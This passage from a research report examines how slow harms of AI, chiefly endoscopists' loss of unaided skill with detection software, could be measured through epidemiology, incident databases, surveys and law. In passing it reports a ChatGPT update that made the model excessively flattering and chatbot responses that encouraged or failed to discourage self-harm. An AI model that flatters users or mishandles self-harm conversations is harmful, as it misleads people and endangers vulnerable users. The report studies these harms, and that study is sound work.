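*Unsafe at any AUC* recommends that organisations decide in advance which warnings will require action, so that people do not have to argue the case each time. Its example is site reliability engineers, who keep large internet services running. Managers agree beforehand how much downtime a service may have, and if it exceeds that limit, the engineers can delay new features. Managers can usually overrule them, but this is deliberately made difficult and requires a review afterwards. A hospital could adopt a similar rule for cancelled practice sessions. This would make known warnings harder to ignore, but would not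 address hazards the analysts had missed.

### Is the loss of a skill a safety problem?

A more basic objection is that many of these losses are not matters of safety. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the meaning of "safety" has broadened. They borrow the idea of concept creep from psychology, where "bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child and now also covers milder acts and adults' behaviour at work. In safety engineering, a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. In discussions of AI, "safety" now also covers new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder ones, such as damage to emotional wellbeing.

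Fearnley and Habli do not say whether broadening the concept of safety is good or bad overall. A broader concept can lead people to notice harms they used to overlook, and can push developers to specify which harms they have dealt with. But if safety includes everything of value, the concept no longer helps anyone set priorities. Fearnley and Habli quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that an international declaration on AI safety had come to include "pretty much all values under the sun". They also cite a journalist's comparison with the US agency that protects workers from physical harm, which few people would ask to prevent discrimination and retrain laid-off workers as well.

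This objection does not apply to the endoscopy example. A missed cancer is a harm to health, so an analysis of deskilling among endoscopists stays within the engineering definition. Slow harms can also fall within it, since engineers already count pollution. An artist's loss of creativity or a population's loss of political influence falls outside it, and STPA can include such losses only because Leveson and Thomas define a loss so broadly. That breadth makes the method flexible but also leaves it open to the charge of concept creep.

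The history of car safety supports looking for more causes of a recognised harm, but gives less support to adding new kinds of harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* recounts that the American car industry used to treat safety as a matter of better roads and better drivers. In 1965 the campaigner Ralph Nader argued that safety also depended on the car's design, including what happened when passengers hit the interior. This broader idea of safety helped make seat belts standard, but Nader was still concerned with physical injury.

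Evidence from practitioners suggests that the difficulties are practical as well as conceptual. *Unsafe at any AUC* cites *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) as evidence that people who build AI struggle to connect controls on individual components with hazards in the whole system. It also cites other studies that found that some practitioners would rather intervene at points the available methods do not consider, and that their employers' structures and incentives hinder them. Rismani and colleagues warn that STPA takes time and expertise, which companies may not provide.

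The Dutch ombudsman staff had a different doubt. One said their work was about "the human interest" and that looking at systems was a completely different way of thinking. Another noticed that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map. A control structure can show where a wrongly refused applicant could complain, but it shows little of how the refusal affected that person's life. Analysts will have to ask the people affected which losses matter most to them.

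## How would epidemiologists study AI use as an exposure?

A hazard analysis can describe how endoscopists might lose skill, but someone has to measure their skill to find out whether they have. Epidemiologists, who study the causes and spread of disease in populations, are used to harms that take decades to appear. Their best-known success was showing that smoking causes lung cancer.

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947, according to Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill's *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950). The cause wasn't clear from the death records, and individual doctors could not identify it from their own patients, since most smokers never got the disease and some non-smokers did. Around 1950, several research teams compared the past habits of people with and without lung cancer and came to strongly suspect cigarettes.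 In 1951, Doll and Hill began a more direct test by asking doctors how much they smoked, then tracking who died and of what.

### The British Doctors Study

For the study described in *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2004), researchers sent a questionnaire to every doctor in the UK whose address the British Medical Association knew, and 34,439 men gave usable answers. Doctors were easy to trace because they had to stay on the medical register to practise. The researchers asked about smoking again five times over the next 40 years, and at least 94% replied each time. They withdrew about 3,000 men, mostly for moving abroad, and lost track of only 248 of the rest in half a century.

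*Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005) reports that 1,052 of the doctors had died of lung cancer by 2001. Interpreting that count requires a denominator, here the number of men multiplied by the years the researchers followed them. The lung cancer death rate per 100,000 men per year was 16.9 among lifelong non-smokers, the comparison group, and 249.0 among men who smoked only cigarettes, almost fifteen times as high. It was 130.6 among those who smoked fewer than 15 cigarettes a day, 415.2 among those who smoked 25 or more, and 68.8 among men who had given up.

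These figures are hard to explain unless smoking causes lung cancer. The men had described their habits before they died, heavier smokers died more often, and those who quit died less often than those who continued. Smokers also drank more, which may explain some of their extra deaths from other causes, such as cirrhosis, but hardly a fifteenfold difference in lung cancer.

The study confirmed the link with lung cancer within three years, but the full harm took far longer to emerge. In the 1950s, smokers aged 70 to 89 died at 1.16 times the rate of non-smokers their age. In the 1990s the ratio was 2.83, because the later group had smoked cigarettes heavily since their youth. Even in the 1980s, researchers greatly underestimated the danger of smoking throughout adult life, because nobody had yet followed a generation that had done so to the end of their lives. Early studies of deskilling could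 mislead in the same way, because most of the endoscopists in them had practised for years before computer-aided detection (CADe) existed, and doctors who use it from their first day may respond differently.

### Finding a cause and tracking it

The death records of the 1920s and 1930s were surveillance without a known cause. Doll and Hill's research established the cause, and health agencies could then track smoking, which changes decades before the death rate does. In endoscopy, research would first have to establish whether using CADe lowers doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate (ADR). Hospitals could then track how often each doctor works without the software. A hospital that tracked only detection rates might notice a fall but, as in Poland, be unable to tell whether the doctors or the patients had changed.

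Public health agencies can act before scientists understand how an exposure causes harm. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, points out that the US Surgeon General issued a report against smoking in 1964, decades before anyone knew how tobacco smoke causes cancer at the molecular level. But researchers have to agree on how to measure what they study. Early cholesterol tests were too inconsistent for researchers to compare populations, until a US programme gave more than 500 laboratories a common reference method. Endoscopists already share a measure, the adenoma detection rate, but most other occupations have nothing comparable.

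Tempest-Walters proposes a standard record of professionals' exchanges with AI, in which a language model scores each AI answer against policy and evidence and records whether the professional overrode it. He has not yet tested this at scale. The record would measure the quality of decisions the professional and the AI make together, so it could miss a professional's loss of skill if those decisions stayed good.

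### Why case reports missed rofecoxib

Drug regulators rely heavily on passive surveillance, in which doctors and patients report suspected side effects. In active surveillance, researchers search existing records for illnesses that are more common among people who take a drug, whether or not anyone has suspected a link. The painkiller rofecoxib shows how much the choice can matter. It went on sale in 1999, and more than 80 million people had taken it by September 2004, when its manufacturer withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke.

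Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, reconstructed what each kind of surveillance could have detected. The first report of a heart attack linked to rofecoxib reached the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects at the end of 2003. The reports passed the usual statistical threshold for a warning only in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had left the market. The database eventually held 2,422 such reports, and in 93% of them the heart attack happened before the withdrawal but people reported it only after the danger became public.

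Doctors had little reason to connect rofecoxib with heart attacks earlier. Heart attacks are common among older people, and arthritis, for which many patients took the drug, can itself raise the risk. Suppose rofecoxib increased heart attacks from 10 to 15 a year per 1,000 patients. A family doctor with 20 patients on the drug would expect 0.2 heart attacks among them each year at the old rate and 0.3 at the new one. The doctor could not notice that difference.

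The difference shows up when researchers pool records from enough patients. Patadia and colleagues searched the health records of 30 million people in four European countries and found a warning sign dating from the third quarter of 2000, four years before one appeared in case reports. Heart attacks were 4.5 times as frequent among people taking rofecoxib as among those not taking it, though the ratio later settled at about two. Their method did not correct for other differences between the two groups. In practice, researchers running the search at the time might also have had to wait up to a year for the records.

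*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) compared each patient with themselves to avoid the problem of differences between patients. It used British records to check whether people were more likely to be taking rofecoxib just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure than some months earlier. This method revealed the danger within two years of the drug's launch, while a comparison between patients took three. However, rofecoxib sales were growing, which inflates the result, because more people take an increasingly popular drug over time even if it is harmless. The method also works best for sudden illnesses and brief exposures, so it would be poorly suited to studying deskilling.

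Even totals for a whole population can suggest a harm. *The Tell-Tale Heart* reports that hospital stays for heart attacks rose by 18.5% while rofecoxib was on the market, and closely tracked prescriptions of rofecoxib and a similar drug. Stays for appendicitis and pneumonia did not follow the same pattern, which makes a general change in hospital use a less likely explanation.

Passive reporting would work even worse for missed polyps, because a patient can notice a heart attack but not a missed polyp. Databases of AI incidents have the same weakness. But active surveillance also depends on someone recording the outcome. Hospitals record heart attacks whatever the cause, but nobody routinely records what an endoscopist would have found without CADe.

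Existing plans for monitoring medical AI would not fill this gap. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. The paper proposes regular statistical tests of whether a tool has become less accurate. CADe could pass all of these tests even if the doctors using it were losing their skill.

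### AI as an exposure

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for studying AI's effects on health. It compares today's short experiments to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory, which can reveal a mechanism but not the result of years of eating that way.

Parikh and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on air pollution, where ambient exposure is pollution in the shared air and personal exposure is what an individual breathes in. Personal AI exposure means using AI directly and by choice. Ambient exposure means being subject to AI that others use, as when an algorithm ranks the news or decides who waits longest in an emergency department. An endoscopist who uses computer-aided detection (CADe) has personal exposure, and the patient has ambient exposure. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that the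 categories overlap. For example, a doctor whose hospital leaves CADe on by default uses it directly but has hardly chosen to.

For personal exposure, they propose recording access, the set of tools a person uses, intensity, purpose and dependency. Two endoscopists might use the same software equally often, but one might watch for its boxes from the start while the other searches first and uses the boxes as a check. Researchers who recorded only intensity would miss this difference. Dependency is awkward to include because, in a study of deskilling, it is partly the outcome researchers want to explain. Adjusting for it as though it were part of the cause could hide the effect they were looking for.

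AI can also play four different roles in a study:

- As an exposure, it is the suspected cause. Using CADe might lower a doctor's unaided detection.
- As a confounder, it influences both the suspected cause and the outcome. If CADe lets a hospital schedule more patients per day and also changes how doctors search, a study that ignored it might wrongly blame the busier schedule for missed polyps.
- As a mediator, it is a step between a cause and its effect. A rich hospital might find more adenomas because it can afford CADe.
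- As an effect modifier, it changes the strength of some other relationship. A doctor's experience might matter less to the detection rate when CADe is on.

Parikh and colleagues say that direct evidence for the mediator and modifier roles is still lacking. They illustrate how their framework could be applied by outlining a study of chatbots and depression. Researchers would enrol adolescents aged 13 to 17 who had never been diagnosed with depression and record their chatbot use for 12 months through self-reports and phone logs. They would count new cases, defined by a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire, and adjust for earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships. The hardest part would be ruling out that adolescents who were already becoming depressed had turned to the chatbot for support.

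### A cohort study of deskilling

A cohort study follows a group of people over time, as Doll and Hill did. One for endoscopists could copy most of their design.

| Element | British Doctors Study | Endoscopists |
|---|---|---|
| Case definition | Death from lung cancer | Share of polyps spotted without CADe falls five points or more below the doctor's starting score |
| Exposure | Smoking, from six questionnaires | Share of colonoscopies with CADe on, from the software's logs, and which version |
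| Denominator | Years of follow-up per man | Years of follow-up per doctor |
| Comparison group | Lifelong non-smokers | Doctors at hospitals without CADe |
| Follow-up | 50 years | At least five years, including doctors who change hospital |

Researchers would enrol the doctors before their hospitals installed CADe, so that the software could not have affected their starting scores. Every six months, each doctor would watch a fresh set of recorded examinations without the software's boxes and point out the polyps. Trainees would need a separate analysis because they have no skill to lose yet. For them, the outcome would be whether they reached the same standard as earlier trainees at the same stage.

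The researchers would also have to record anything else that might affect the scores or the choice to use CADe, including each doctor's experience and yearly number of colonoscopies, the cameras, the time allowed per patient, and the patients' ages and reasons for referral.

Recordings do not test how well a doctor steers the tube, so the study would also need some unaided colonoscopies on real patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the ADR from 28% to 26%, it would need about 7,700 unaided colonoscopies in each group, and more if doctors differed a lot. That means about 65 doctors per group, each doing ten a month for a year. The whole Norwegian trial included only about 5,000 colonoscopies. Unaided colonoscopies also give doctors practice, so the study might preserve the skill whose loss it was meant to measure. The researchers could limit this by scheduling them only at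 the beginning and end, and relying on recordings in between.

At the end, they should test each doctor on the first day without CADe and again several weeks later, to tell a lapse of attention from a lasting loss of skill. *When AI performs, what remains?*, an October 2026 review of generative AI and human ability, warns that effects measured immediately after people lose access to AI may not last.

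### Where AI differs from tobacco

A vendor can change CADe overnight, whereas a cigarette stays much the same from month to month. Chatbots also adapt to each user, so two daily users may have quite different exposures. Researchers can use sudden changes as natural experiments. If an update made CADe mark far fewer polyps, they could compare hospitals with and without the update. Parikh and colleagues suggest using new laws and changes to chatbots' safety filters in the same way. But such an experiment measures the effect of one change over a fairly short time. Skill may take years to fade, and by then the vendor will have released several more updates.

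One doctor's use of AI can also affect other doctors. A trainee who never switches CADe on may still learn less if the senior doctor has stopped explaining how to search. Comparing users with non-users in the same hospital would then understate the harm, because the non-users would be harmed too. Researchers can instead compare whole hospitals in a staggered roll-out, where hospitals install the software at different times, ideally in random order. Comparing hospitals would still miss effects that spread between them. If the whole country ran short of people who could teach unaided searching, hospitals without CADe would also be affected, and the comparison might show no difference.

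A staggered roll-out also stops providing a comparison group once the last hospital has the software, and hospitals are unlikely to wait five years for something they believe finds more adenomas. Only 17% of the British doctors had never smoked, but that was enough for a comparison, and many people still don't use chatbots. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 49% of US adults said that they did not use them. However, people who abstain are not typical. Parikh and colleagues cite a survey in which 73% of adults who had not finished high school rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of graduates. Ambient exposure is even harder to avoid. Researchers could compare heavy with light exposure, or countries with different rules, but countries differ in many other ways.

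The people who use AI most may have differed from other people before they started. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* and found that daily users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Daily users were also younger, richer and better educated. The survey measured AI use and mood at the same time, so it can't show whether AI use made people depressed or depressed people turned to AI.

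The same team tried to separate these explanations with target trial emulation. Researchers write down the randomised trial they would have liked to run, including who could join and when follow-up would begin. They then find people in existing data who fit that plan and adjust for differences between those who did and did not use AI. Perlis and colleagues applied this method to surveys from June 2024 to January 2025 in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026). On a 27-point depression scale, the scores of people who used AI several times a week changed by 0.18 points less than other people's, with an interval from 0.94 less to 0.59 more. In the larger survey, people who used AI once a day had scored about one point higher than those who never used it. Given the emulated trial's result, AI is unlikely to have caused a difference of that size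 within a few months.

But only 16% of the participants came back for the follow-up, compared with at least 94% in the study of British doctors. If people who became depressed were less likely to return, the result could be wrong. The method also cannot adjust for anything that nobody measured. This is a bigger problem for deskilling than it was for smoking, because an unmeasured difference between groups could easily produce a fall in detection from 28% to 26%, but not a fifteenfold rise in cancer deaths.

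Unlike smoking, AI use often benefits people, and an average effect can conceal gains for some and losses for others. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI did better in an unaided test immediately afterwards and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The gain lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. A cohort study should therefore record how people use AI as well as how much. But the students chose how to use it, so the earlier problem of self-selection applies here too. Researchers could randomly assign the way people use AI, but probably not for the years that a slow harm might take to appear.

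### Does any large survey link AI use to outcomes yet?

In April 2026, Parikh and colleagues knew of no nationally representative survey that linked AI use to health outcomes. The surveys by Perlis and colleagues come close, but their participants had volunteered for online panels, and statistical weighting can only partly make such a group resemble the whole country.

An official US survey may soon provide better data. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Rapid Surveys System Round 8 Questionnaire* (2025) covers anxiety, suicidal thoughts, use of chatbots for emotional support, and whether a chatbot's advice has ever felt harmful. Because the survey measures symptoms and chatbot use at the same time, it would show how often they occur together but not which came first.

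Education has the best data so far on ability. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, included questions about AI in 2025. *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46% of pupils in the OECD's mostly rich member countries used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that in most countries, pupils who did not use chatbots for specific schoolwork tasks scored higher in science than those who did. But pupils who used AI weekly to help them learn more generally did about as well as non-users. Weaker pupils may be more likely to ask a chatbot for answers, and PISA cannot rule this out because it tests different pupils each time.

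None of these surveys measures whether people lose skills they already have. In October 2026, *When AI performs, what remains?* still listed reliable measures of unaided ability and field studies that follow people over time among the main research gaps. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a commentary on chatbots and mental health, likewise calls for independent long-term studies. Nobody appears to have started a large cohort study that follows skilled workers for years and regularly tests them without AI.

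## How well do today's monitoring data reveal change?

Public records of harm from AI come mostly from the news. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a nonprofit collection that opened in 2020, relies on volunteers to submit articles they come across and on editors to decide which ones describe an incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database listed 1,460 incidents and that 123 named people had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies more on software. A news-tracking service groups articles about the same event, and language models pick out those that describe harm or a danger that could plausibly lead to it. The monitor held 9,218 incidents, but some were duplicates, because an event can get a second entry if newspapers return to it more than four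 days later.

A harm reaches either database only if somebody notices it, recognises that AI played a part, records it and tells someone who passes it on, and the database then includes it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that losses at these stages multiply. If half of all cases got through each of the five stages, the database would contain about 3% of them. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car gets through easily, whereas a missed polyp usually goes unnoticed. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), which draws on more than 200 AIID incidents, cites the effect of overreliance on AI in education as a harm that rarely appears as an individual incident.

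Even for harms that make the news, a rising count is hard to interpret because it combines three quantities:

$$\text{reports} = \text{uses} \times \text{harms per use} \times \text{share of harms reported}$$

The count of reported harms doubles if people use the product twice as much, if each use becomes twice as dangerous, or if journalists report twice the share of harms. It can also stay level while a product becomes more dangerous, if journalists lose interest and report a smaller share.

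### Checking the press against official crash reports

California requires companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report every collision within ten days and to report the miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AIID's self-driving incidents month by month. The state received up to 22 reports a month, while the AIID never listed more than four incidents in a month. The correlation between the two was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing two months for news coverage to catch up raised it only to 0.199, which could still be due to chance.

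Abraham and colleagues also assigned each month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", loosely modelled on the phases of an epidemic. They did this once from the press record and once from the collision reports. The two versions agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. They say the comparison covers 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

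The press record could even show change in the wrong direction. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended its operations. Its collision reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But self-driving incidents in the AIID became slightly more frequent over the next six months, as press coverage surged.

The test is a little unfair because the database's self-driving category includes incidents outside California, incidents involving Teslas supervised by a human, and allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its software, none of which would appear in the state's figures. Small numbers also limit the correlation. If journalists had picked up about one in fifteen California collisions, purely at random, and the monthly collision total typically varied by about five, the correlation would still have been only about 0.4.

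These problems would be worse for a slow harm. If news records track crashes this poorly, they are unlikely to reveal a gradual fall in doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate (ADR). Journalists would have nothing to report until a researcher published a study, and that study might become a single entry whether the doctors had lost a little skill or a lot. This inference rests on 75 incidents in one industry, which is not enough to estimate how much worse the records would be.

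Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should interpret the record instead of relying on statistics. They try this themselves, using AIID reports to identify when Waymo and Cruise expanded in California and when Cruise left. But they already knew that history, and no independent panel has repeated the exercise. The approach also requires incident reports, which experts on endoscopy would not have.

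### Deepfakes and a doubtful denominator

The same researchers applied their method to deepfakes, realistic fake images, video or audio of real people, for which no official record exists. The AIID listed 296 incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so as a stand-in for exposure the researchers used data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and star projects that interest them. They added up the stars of eight deepfake projects, halving the weight of a star every two years, and used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for public attention.

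After these adjustments, the level of risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. Abraham and colleagues link the jump to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but the programs came too late to explain it. Their developers created the GitHub repositories on 28 May and 17 August 2023, 14 and 17 months after the jump, according to the entries *Roop* and *FaceFusion* in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

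The date of the jump is uncertain. It moved to February 2022 when the researchers made old stars lose weight faster, and a check at the original rate put it in September 2021. Risk is higher after the jump in all of these versions, but how much higher depends strongly on the stars. Between February and September 2025, the database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than ever before. In a more detailed version of the analysis, the adjusted risk for those months was close to its long-run average because the projects had collected so many stars. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfake tools became less harmful per use or stars grew faster than use. A health agency that used sales of computer-aided detection (CADe) to estimate how much doctors rely on it would have the same difficulty.

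Claims based on these records can spread quickly. In early 2026, a post on the AIID's blog said that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

Even a correct diagnosis might not have led to action. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber suspended testing within days, and regulators knew which company to call. But nobody can recall face-swapping software that people have already copied thousands of times. Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake risk fell after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020 but not after broader measures such as the EU AI Act, and they infer that rules work where a platform can enforce them. This is plausible, but the database gained only about one deepfake incident every three months in 2020, so the apparent drop after TikTok's change depends on very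 few cases. The contrast with Uber is more convincing. It applies equally to a national shortage of people who can teach unaided searching, which no single hospital could reverse.

### Starting from a question

Mengesha and colleagues begin with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. They then look for data that might answer it. Their main example concerns conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these each year the chatbot encourages such thoughts or behaviour, or fails to discourage them.

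The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. Together, the trends give one of four trajectories.

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or level | Rising |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or level |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or level |
| Receding | Falling or level | Falling |

If the data cannot settle both trends, the answer is "unclassifiable".

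The AIID was of little use for measuring the trend in self-harm conversations. It had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. A language model estimated how many harmful conversations each entry described, and the total rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, an apparent increase of at least 5,000 times. Almost all of the increase came from two entries that each combined many cases. One concerned an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other concerned an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

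Mengesha and colleagues made their own estimate from other sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published figures on how often its models responded badly in difficult conversations of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues combined these figures with estimates of how many Americans used chatbots, and arrived at about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from 60% to about 33%. The team's final classification was "mitigating", with medium confidence. A simulation that allowed for errors in the estimates gave this classification a weight of 58.6%, against 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

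The label is more reassuring than the figures, since the number of bad responses rose by two-thirds. The fall in the share of responses that were bad also depends entirely on OpenAI's assessments of its own models, which Mengesha and colleagues assume apply to every other company's chatbots. They acknowledge this weakness, which grew as OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60%.

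The method gives a firmer answer when the data are better. US regulators recorded 537 self-driving crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The estimated distance driven more than tripled, however, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The simulation gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

An analyst could ask a similar question about endoscopy: in how many unaided colonoscopies a year do doctors who normally use computer-aided detection (CADe) miss an adenoma? The answer today would have to be "unclassifiable", because hospitals do not routinely collect the figures. Giving that answer would at least stop anyone from treating missing data as good news.

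But the method could miss a slow harm even with excellent data, because it classes a change of less than about 5% between two periods as level. If missed adenomas increased by 3% a year, every comparison with the previous year would be classed as level, yet after five years doctors would be missing 16% more adenomas. Analysts could avoid this by comparing every year with the last year before CADe was introduced.

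### Reports from the people affected

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting anyone affected by a particular AI system report a bad experience. An administrator would look for patterns across the reports and act on them. One model for this is the US system for reporting suspected vaccine side effects. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Researchers later analysed the pooled reports and found that the extra risk seemed limited to younger men.

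Collecting reports achieves less if nobody looks for patterns. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. Academics have found worrying trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from considering the complaints together.

Users can be quick to report a sudden change. When an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT excessively flattering, they complained online, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. Around the same time, people described relatives who had developed delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, but these accounts brought no comparable response. Dai and colleagues suggest that the delusions were a more complex problem, and that people shared them as individual stories, which put less pressure on a company than evidence of a pattern would.

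Deskilling would be harder still to report, since people often fail to notice it in themselves, as the Turkish pupils did. Records that people create while working may therefore be more useful than complaints. One hospital system studied by Dai and some of the same colleagues collects clinicians' comments on software that writes notes on medical appointments, along with the clinicians' edits to those notes. If clinicians corrected fewer notes each year, either the software would have improved or they would be reading less carefully. Independent reviewers could find out which by checking a sample of the notes.

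### Developers' data and clinical registries

Developers can see how often people use a product and what they ask it to do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have released summary statistics about usage, but that disclosure across the industry is limited. Anthropic's Clio system groups chat transcripts by subject, which can reveal uses nobody thought to look for.

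A single disclosure from OpenAI made the self-harm estimate possible. The drawback of relying on such disclosures is that companies choose what they measure and publish. As of May 2026, Google had not released comparable figures for Gemini, the second most used chatbot.

Usage data could reveal growing reliance, for example if programmers asked for finished code more often and stopped asking for explanations. But only testing them without AI could show whether they had lost any skill.

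A clinical registry, such as Norway's for endoscopy, avoids some of these problems because hospitals enter results whether or not anything has gone wrong. It therefore provides a denominator as well as a count. A registry covering a whole country could also collect results from the thousands of colonoscopies performed without AI that researchers would need to detect a fall in the adenoma detection rate (ADR) from 28% to 26%.

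But this works only if hospitals record whether CADe was on and the patients examined without it resemble the others. If doctors switched it off mainly for quick or straightforward examinations, their detection rate without it might look low for reasons unrelated to skill. A registry would therefore need a rule setting the days without CADe in advance, as the Polish trial did.

### What the law requires

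Mengesha and colleagues summarised the main legal duties as they stood in May 2026.

| Rule | Who it applies to | Duty | Does it need an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Report serious incidents to national authorities | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | Yes |
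| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Monitor systems after release | No |
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 3.5 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Monitor models after release | No |
| California's SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Report catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Report catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | Yes |

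The reporting duties would add little to public knowledge of slow harms. The EU's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms most people would consider serious, and the authorities that receive the reports do not have to combine or publish them. The California and New York laws do not require public disclosure either. At the time of the summary, no other jurisdiction required reports specifically of AI incidents.

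The monitoring duties are better suited to revealing change, because they require providers to collect and analyse relevant data even when nothing has gone wrong. However, neither Article 72 nor the voluntary Code of Practice specifies how to analyse the data. If CADe counts as a high-risk system, its vendor could probably comply by checking that the software still marks polyps accurately. The hospital would hold the data on how well doctors find polyps without the software, but Article 72 places its duty on the provider. As Mengesha and colleagues describe them, the rules allow a provider to look for deskilling but do not clearly require anyone to do so.

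Abraham and colleagues recommend extending Article 73 to all types of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest. They also recommend protecting companies that disclose near misses. These changes would improve the record of crashes and fraud, but a hospital whose doctors were slowly losing skill would still have no incident to report. To cover deskilling, a law would have to require hospitals to measure doctors' unaided performance at fixed intervals, even with no reason to suspect a problem.

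## Can erosion be detected before it becomes irreversible?

People can usually relearn a skill that an earlier generation lost. But the loss is irreversible in practice if relearning would take longer or cost more than society will accept. For example, a country whose endoscopists could no longer find polyps without software could train new ones. Patients would have worse examinations for years in the meantime, though, and the country might decide to accept whatever the software could find.

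Ordinary decisions can make a loss of skill irreversible. Experts retire, taking with them whatever they never taught or wrote down. Employers stop hiring trainees, so nobody replaces the experts. Organisations scrap their manual systems, which cost money to maintain and are seldom used. Eventually, switching the AI off seems too risky even for a one-day test, so nobody finds out how much skill is left.

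### Fewer trainees now, fewer experts later

The supply of trainees is the easiest of these to track, because job advertisements and payrolls leave records. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a study which found that, after the release of ChatGPT, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 16% in relative terms. It also cites evidence that junior employment fell relative to senior employment in firms that adopted AI, mainly because they hired fewer juniors. Few people would notice a drop in hiring, since nobody loses a job. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that US advertisements for entry-level jobs fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while those for senior jobs rose by 14.7%.

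AI may not be the main cause of the decline in junior hiring. An analysis cited in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* found that, in the most exposed occupations, junior and senior advertisements had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. A general hiring slowdown hurts young people most because more of them are looking for a first job. Many jobs exposed to AI can also be done from home, and *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites a study in which the link between AI and junior hiring weakened once the researchers accounted for remote work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear effect of AI on total employment.

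For the supply of experts, though, the cause matters less than the number of people in training. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), a paper on software engineers, accepts that it is hard to show that AI reduced junior hiring, but argues that junior roles are changing anyway. If firms train too few engineers this year, they will be short of senior engineers in ten years, whatever the reason.

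Managers may still want juniors for difficult work. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* reports an experiment in which managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring an entry-level worker when tasks were more complex, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. This is only partly reassuring, because beginners usually start with simple tasks.

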